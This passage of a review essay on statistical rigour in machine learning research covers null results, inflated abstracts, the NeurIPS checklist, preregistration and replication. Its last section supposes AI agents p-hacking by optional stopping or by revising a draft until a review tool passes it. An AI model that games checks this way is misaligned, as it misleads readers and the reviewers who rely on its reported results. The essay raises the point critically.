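Fast reviewing may also help explain why machine learning papers use less statistical inference. NeurIPS 2021 took four months from the submission deadline to its decisions, and authors had one week to write their first response to the reviews. A referee at a leading economics journal can ask for a new analysis and wait months for it, but a conference reviewer has to judge roughly what was submitted because the programme has a fixed date. Fast publication does let rivals test a method sooner. The link between speed and missing statistics is reasonable but untested, since none of these studies followed the same papers through both systems.

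### Null results and strong claims

An author who repeats an experiment with five random seeds and finds that the gain has vanished will have trouble publishing the result. Pineau and colleagues write that publishing a new positive finding takes much less evidence than overturning an old one. Herrmann and colleagues describe the same bias and cite Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), who observed that reviewers of purely experimental papers often ask for a theoretical justification or a better score in some application. Reviewers also reject such papers for lack of novelty.

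The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* considers studies that try to reproduce earlier results, NeurIPS has had a track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021, and a workshop series called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" collects ideas that worked less well than hoped. Herrmann and colleagues welcome these outlets but do not want such work confined to workshops, which may carry less prestige. Nobody knows how many null results stay unpublished, since machine learning has no register of experiments like the one for clinical trials.

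Machine learning researchers have been making their claims in stronger language. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted words that exaggerate importance, novelty or certainty in the abstracts of NeurIPS papers. The rate rose about 50%, from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. It rose more slowly in preprints from other fields.

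Word counts don't show whether the results also became more impressive, so *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) tried to hold the results constant. For each of 8,485 ICLR submissions, a language model read the methods and results and wrote 30 new abstracts in different styles, from cautious to visionary. Another model compared these with the real abstract and judged which made stronger claims. The real abstracts became markedly bolder after 2023, mostly because authors had begun using language models to help them write. Some of the hype may therefore be unintentional.

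Papers with bold abstracts received more citations and media attention, even among papers with similar review scores. This is a correlation, and ambitious authors may choose more popular topics. But it suggests that reporting uncertainty could also reduce the attention a paper gets after acceptance, because a lead of "0.6 points, plus or minus 0.7" is difficult to present as a breakthrough.

Companies also have a commercial incentive to leave out confidence intervals. They announce new models with tables of benchmark scores, which customers and investors read as a ranking, so a developer that reports overlapping intervals tells buyers that its product may be no better than a rival's. In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high score on Chatbot Arena, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released. The leaderboard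 publishes confidence intervals, but they could not have revealed that the two versions were different.

Governments rely on the same scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks, notes that benchmarks are now used as assurances of safety and that US AI policy has referred to them. Commercial motives probably discourage companies from reporting uncertainty, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

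### The same pressure in psychology and economics

Like machine learning researchers, psychologists and economists need positive results to publish. Their journals asked for p-values, so they responded with p-hacking, trying different analyses until one gave a p-value below the threshold. Machine learning reviewers asked for the highest score, so researchers tuned their methods and often left out significance tests.

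If conferences required only that results be significant, authors who now omit tests might therefore turn to p-hacking. By the calculation above, a useless method has a 2.5% chance of a significant win when researchers run five seeds each of the method and the baseline and test the difference. If they try 20 useless variants, each against fresh runs of the baseline, they have a 40% chance of at least one significant win, which they can publish with a correctly performed test.

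Herrmann and colleagues also warn against routine statistical testing. They argue that adding tests to a biased or vaguely defined experiment does little to make its results more informative, and they cite the view that ritual use of tests is largely to blame for failed replications in other fields. Like Drummond, they object that benchmark datasets are not a random sample from any defined population. In their view, conference organisers who ask authors only whether they ran statistical tests, without further guidance, are doing close to the opposite of what the field needs.

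Herrmann and colleagues are not against testing. Their position paper mainly argues that researchers present exploratory work as if it had confirmed something, and Lange and colleagues later made the same point about statistics. Herrmann and colleagues want more comparisons by people who are about equally familiar with all the methods and have no new one to promote. They want these comparisons to fix the design and datasets in advance and use enough datasets to detect a difference. They also want more replications and more experiments that aim to explain when and why a method works.

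Statistical tests cannot repair a bad experiment, but the risk of p-hacking is a weak reason to leave out measures of uncertainty, because comparisons without them can also be misleading. Comparing a single run of each method declares a useless method the winner half the time, and rerunning until the first win does so 83% of the time. Readers are better off with an honest t-test, even though authors could abuse the test.

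Authors also have reasons to avoid the neutral comparisons that Herrmann and colleagues recommend. These papers take more work than ordinary ones, because the team has to tune every method with equal care, and they have no new method to put in the title. Herrmann and colleagues ask senior researchers to let their students write such papers anyway, and say that in their experience some become highly cited even when the major conferences are reluctant to accept them. A student who needs an acceptance this year would take a considerable risk by following that advice.

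## Checklists, preregistration and other attempts at reform

Conference organisers can change incentives that individual authors cannot, because they decide what every submission must contain. Since 2019 they have mostly done this by requiring authors to answer questions about their own papers.

### The NeurIPS checklist

Pilots and surgeons use checklists to prevent oversights, and medical journals use them to make sure reports of clinical trials include everything important. Pineau and colleagues, who ran the NeurIPS reproducibility programme, drew heavily on a checklist from the journal *Nature* for their own. NeurIPS tried it on accepted papers in 2018 and required it for all submissions in 2019. In 2021 the conference introduced a broader checklist that also covers ethics and effects on society. Dozens of researchers contributed to it (NeurIPS, 2021).

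The question about error bars has become more demanding, as Recht has traced for the years since 2021:

| Year | What authors had to say |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Whether the paper had clearly defined error bars |
| 2021 | Whether they reported error bars, for example across random seeds |
| 2023 | Whether they reported error bars or other information about statistical significance |
| 2024 | Whether the error bars were suitable and correctly defined, with rules for calculating and describing them |

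Authors may answer "yes" if at least their main experiments have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should state what variation the bars capture (such as new seeds or new data splits), how they calculated them, and whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Readers need these details to interpret a result such as "81 ± 0.5", and many of the 2017 papers left them out. Authors should also avoid bars that extend to impossible values, such as a bar of two points either way on an accuracy of 99%, which would reach 101%.

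Answering "no" to a question on the NeurIPS checklist has few consequences. In its paper template, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that it will reject a paper without the checklist before review, but that a "no" with a proper justification is perfectly acceptable and generally not grounds for rejection. Its example of a justification is that error bars would take too much computation. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably on whether others can reproduce the main results, but it gives no such warning about the question on error bars.

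The answers are also open to interpretation. For the error-bar question, "not applicable" is supposed to mean that a paper has no experiments, but the general instructions let the same answer mean that the information is not available. *Structured Masked Diffusion for Shared-Codebook Unsourced Random Access Decoding* (2026) admits that it has only single scores, with no intervals or tests. *Regional Explanations* (2026) answers "yes" because its results are aggregated over 50 runs. Its justification does not mention the spread across runs, which a reader needs to judge a difference, although averaging does make a score more stable. A paper could also answer "yes" based on a paired t-test across ten overlapping folds, the invalid test that Zeng and colleagues found in biomedical research.

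### What changed after the checklists

Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the NeurIPS 2019 checklist led to better papers. Authors answered "yes" for 87% of submissions when asked whether they had clearly defined their measures or statistics, but judged error bars not applicable for 36%. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful for judging a paper. Some answers may also have been inaccurate. Authors said they had provided code for about 40% of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers, although some reviewers may not have noticed the code.

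In natural language processing, Magnusson and colleagues found that authors reported summary statistics and hyperparameters more often after a similar checklist was introduced in 2020. But reporting may have been improving anyway, and comparing papers from before and after cannot separate that trend from the checklist's effect.

Coakley and colleagues used language models to read 56,800 papers published at five leading conferences from 2014 to 2024, and checked the 52,328 empirical ones for seven kinds of documentation. The share of papers with both public code and public data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. Most of the trends in documentation began before the conferences had checklists.

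One study compared how fast each kind of documentation was spreading before and after each conference introduced its checklist. The spread was faster afterwards in 15 of 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than expected by chance (p = 0.84).

| Conference | Checklist introduced | Kinds of documentation that improved faster afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 5 of 7 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 1 of 7 |
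| IJCAI | 2021 | 4 of 7 |
| ICLR | 2022 (optional statement) | 3 of 7 |
| ICML | 2023 | 2 of 7 |

This evidence against checklists is weaker than it looks. The use of public datasets had reached 91% by 2024, so its growth had to slow whether or not checklists worked. There were only two years of data after ICML's checklist. The share of papers describing their hardware did grow faster at every conference after checklists were introduced, and at NeurIPS its growth rose from 0.8 percentage points a year to 11.7. Authors can describe their hardware in one sentence, whereas error bars across seeds may require days of extra computing. Checklists may therefore work best when the missing information takes almost no effort to supply.

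The seven kinds of documentation are public code, public data, data splits, pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm), hardware, software versions and the experimental setup. None of them concerns uncertainty, and a paper could provide all seven but report results from a single training run. The study therefore shows that the field became more open, but not that it used statistical inference more.

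Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They applied success rates from an earlier study rather than rerunning the papers themselves. In that study, other researchers reproduced six of seven papers with code and data, and five of 15 with data alone. The 95% interval is about 49% to 97% for the first rate and about 15% to 58% for the second.

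### Preregistration

A checklist applies to a finished paper, so it cannot reveal which experiments the authors left out. Preregistration can reveal these omissions, as trial registries do in medicine.

A preregistered plan to compare a new method with a baseline might specify three datasets, one scoring rule, 50 tuning trials for each method, and a t-test comparing their average scores over five new random seeds each. A team that followed the plan could not keep rerunning its own method until it beat the baseline. Salaudeen and Hardt limited their tuning choices in advance for a similar reason when they built ImageNot.

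Preregistration is less useful against other errors. Muchlinski's team could have preregistered its method of filling in missing values and still leaked civil war outcomes into the test data. A team using a public benchmark, like economists using public datasets, also cannot easily prove that it wrote its plan before working with the data.

Vaccaro has designed a template for experiments that treat AI agents like human participants. Researchers using it record each model's exact version and settings and the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording can change the results. They name the main outcome, the test and the rule for what counts as a finding. They also say what they will do when a model refuses to answer, since dropping or repeating such cases can shift the result. If another model will grade the answers, they fix its version and instructions too.

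Researchers who preregister a study may still depart from their plan if they disclose and justify the change. They can also write possible changes into the plan in advance. For example, they might plan to give a model 500 more tokens (pieces of text) of context if it gets less than 20% of the pilot questions right, and to switch to harder questions if it gets more than 90% right. Exploratory work is exempt from these rules as long as it is labeled as exploratory.

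A plan written in advance could prevent the kind of selective reporting that Vaccaro demonstrated with 2,430 versions of one experiment. The experiment measured anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could truthfully report that three models from different families all showed human-like anchoring, after picking that combination from a much larger set in which most results were different. If the researcher had named the three models beforehand, their agreement would be meaningful evidence.

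The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that there is little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because nothing else discourages a long search. At Horton's prices, running all 2,430 versions would cost 2,430 dollars, less than many laboratories spend on one study with people, and would take about 20 hours.

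A dishonest researcher could run all the experiments first and then preregister the version that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore requires a history of the pilot tests and a signed statement that data collection has not begun. A determined cheat could still lie, though making a false statement is riskier than saying nothing. The requirements probably help honest researchers more, since they may not realise how much their pilot tests influenced the final design.

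### Replications and refutations

Conferences have also tried to reward people for checking others' work. For the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility challenge, volunteers from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 accepted papers, about one in eight. Many did so as a course project. Reviewers assessed 84 of the reports, and the journal *ReScience C*, which specialises in replications, published a small selection. By 2020 the challenge covered papers from seven conferences.

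These projects mostly test whether someone who follows a paper's instructions gets the same results. Help from the original authors seems to matter a lot. In Edward Raff's study of 255 papers, which Pineau and colleagues cite, attempts succeeded 85% of the time when the authors helped and 4% of the time when they did not reply. But authors who knew that their results were sound may have been more willing to help.

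In June 2025, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues) proposed a bigger step, a dedicated place at conferences for papers that challenge earlier work. It argues that rapid growth has led conferences to accept misleading, incorrect and perhaps even fraudulent studies. David Donoho, a co-author, credits the field's progress to how easily researchers can rerun each other's experiments, but a failed rerun does little to correct the record if nobody publishes it.

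NeurIPS now lets authors label a submission "Negative Results". Under its reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026), such a result must run counter to a popularly held understanding and matter to an important question, so an experiment that merely failed to turn out as hoped does not qualify. A careful study showing that a popular technique does not work could qualify, but a student's rerun of a little-known method with five seeds that finds no gain probably would not.

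Favoring surprising failures makes sense for a conference with limited reviewing time, but it leaves the record of ordinary methods as one-sided as before. A surprising failure is also more likely than an expected one to come from a mistake in the experiment. Journals and tracks that judge replications by how well they were done avoid this problem.

### The dispute over mandates

Recht objects to the error-bar question partly because, he says, nobody has explained why, or whether, the checklist's statistical guidance improves papers. NeurIPS called the 2021 version experimental but had no control group. By Recht's count, the checklist has grown to 3,800 words, twice its original length, with three times as many items. He thinks a drug regulator has good reason to require tests, but he does not see whom the rules help when a researcher runs some code ten times.

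He also finds it telling that NeurIPS asks authors to explain the assumptions behind their error bars but does not require them to release code, and he blames the companies that publish there. The evidence on this is mixed. Coakley and colleagues found no systematic difference in documentation between academic and industry papers over the whole period, and industry papers have been better documented since 2018. But companies may publish only the work they are willing to share.

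Andrew Gelman, in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), is as scornful of the checklist as Recht, though he is a statistician. He singles out the advice that authors should not call a bar of two standard errors a "96%" interval unless they have checked that the errors follow a bell curve. (Under a bell curve, such a bar covers 95.4%.) Gelman thinks checklists can be useful, but that required steps should meet a higher standard than optional ones. He also does not consider a bad checklist an argument against statistics. Hullman, who had questioned why some researchers dismiss the reporting of uncertainty, complained that Recht wrongly portrayed her as wanting more rules like NeurIPS's.

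None of the three defends the checklist, but they disagree about how much a researcher should do to show that a result is not due to luck or selection. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025) that a claim is unwarranted if little or nothing has been done to find its flaws. If researchers report only the cases where algorithm A beats algorithm B, a small p-value is misleading because the procedure made a win easy to find. Mayo considers preregistration and corrections for selection relevant remedies, but her standard does not depend on any particular test.

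In the discussion after the talk that became Mayo's article, another philosopher, Ben Jantzen, argued that leaderboards do not meet her standard, because competitors can climb a public ranking without doing better on unseen data. Mayo replied that competitions have safeguards, such as hidden data and limits on submissions. Recht, who was in the audience, was not worried. His own formal analysis implies that competitors could climb this way, but he does not see it happening in practice and has written that he has "no idea why". Jantzen also sees little reason to think that benchmark data represent the systems to which people will apply a model. When researchers tested ImageNet models on newly collected images, the models' ranking stayed largely the same, which supports Recht, but their accuracy fell, which supports Jantzen.

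*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post on Gelman's blog, warns that requiring useful habits such as preregistration and sensitivity analysis in every paper can lead researchers to neglect theory and exploratory work in order to look rigorous. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue that correct statistics cannot make up for a baseless premise, such as the idea that photographs of faces can be used to predict criminality. They describe six kinds of rigour, only one of which concerns methods, and deliberately set no rigid criteria.

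As the sceptics argue, there is so far no good evidence that the NeurIPS checklist question has made authors test their results more often, and no strong reason to expect it, since they can answer "no" with little consequence. But Recht's preferred rule of open code, data and models also has a gap. Vaccaro notes that published code lets others repeat the final experiment but does not show the versions that the authors tried and dropped. Briefly stating how many versions they tried would fill much of that gap with little extra work.

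### Research by AI agents

AI agents can now write code, run experiments and draft papers with little supervision. A team could have an agent tune every baseline overnight, add seeds and run the ablations that a student would skip before a deadline. This mainly saves labour. Five seeds in the earlier example would still cost 2,400 dollars in computing, so agents help most with work that needs little computing, such as calculating intervals or evaluating a finished model several times.

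Agents can also search for a favourable result faster than any person. The table shows how often an agent would find at least one significant difference at the 0.05 level if no real difference existed. In the first case, the agent repeatedly adds a batch of runs to the same comparison and retests, stopping when the result is significant. In the second, it tests a new variant each time, unrelated to the others.

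| Number of tests | Adding runs to one comparison | Trying a new variant each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |

The first column shows that running more seeds does not necessarily solve the problem. Mayo uses the term "optional stopping" for testing repeatedly as runs are added and stopping once the result is significant. An agent told to "keep going until the result is significant" would do this. Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the number of runs beforehand or using a stricter threshold for each interim test.

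One advantage of agents over people is that software can record everything they do. Vaccaro encourages researchers who experiment on closed models to archive complete logs, and doing the same for agents would let readers count how many variants an agent tried before the one in the paper. Current rules do not require such logs. In its conference handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to describe an agent's part in their method if it is important, original or non-standard, and exempts basic help with code. The checklist comes closest to the problem in its question about computing resources. In its guidance on that question, NeurIPS (2022) noted that a project may have used more computing than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments.

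Some researchers hope that AI will also check papers. Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *ARA*, built a system that reads a paper, maps how its data, methods, experiments and results connect, and judges whether someone could reconstruct the work from the text. Its judgments matched the outcomes of human replication studies 61% of the time. It does not run any code, and a paper that describes every step clearly can still report only the luckiest of 50 variants.

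Many reviewers already use language models. Riehl and colleagues cite surveys in which about 19% of reviewers reported doing so in 2025 and more than half in 2026. The post on Gelman's blog warns that even a tool that only shows human reviewers which checks a paper passed will affect what authors produce. An agent could run a draft through such a tool repeatedly, changing the analysis each time, until the paper passed.
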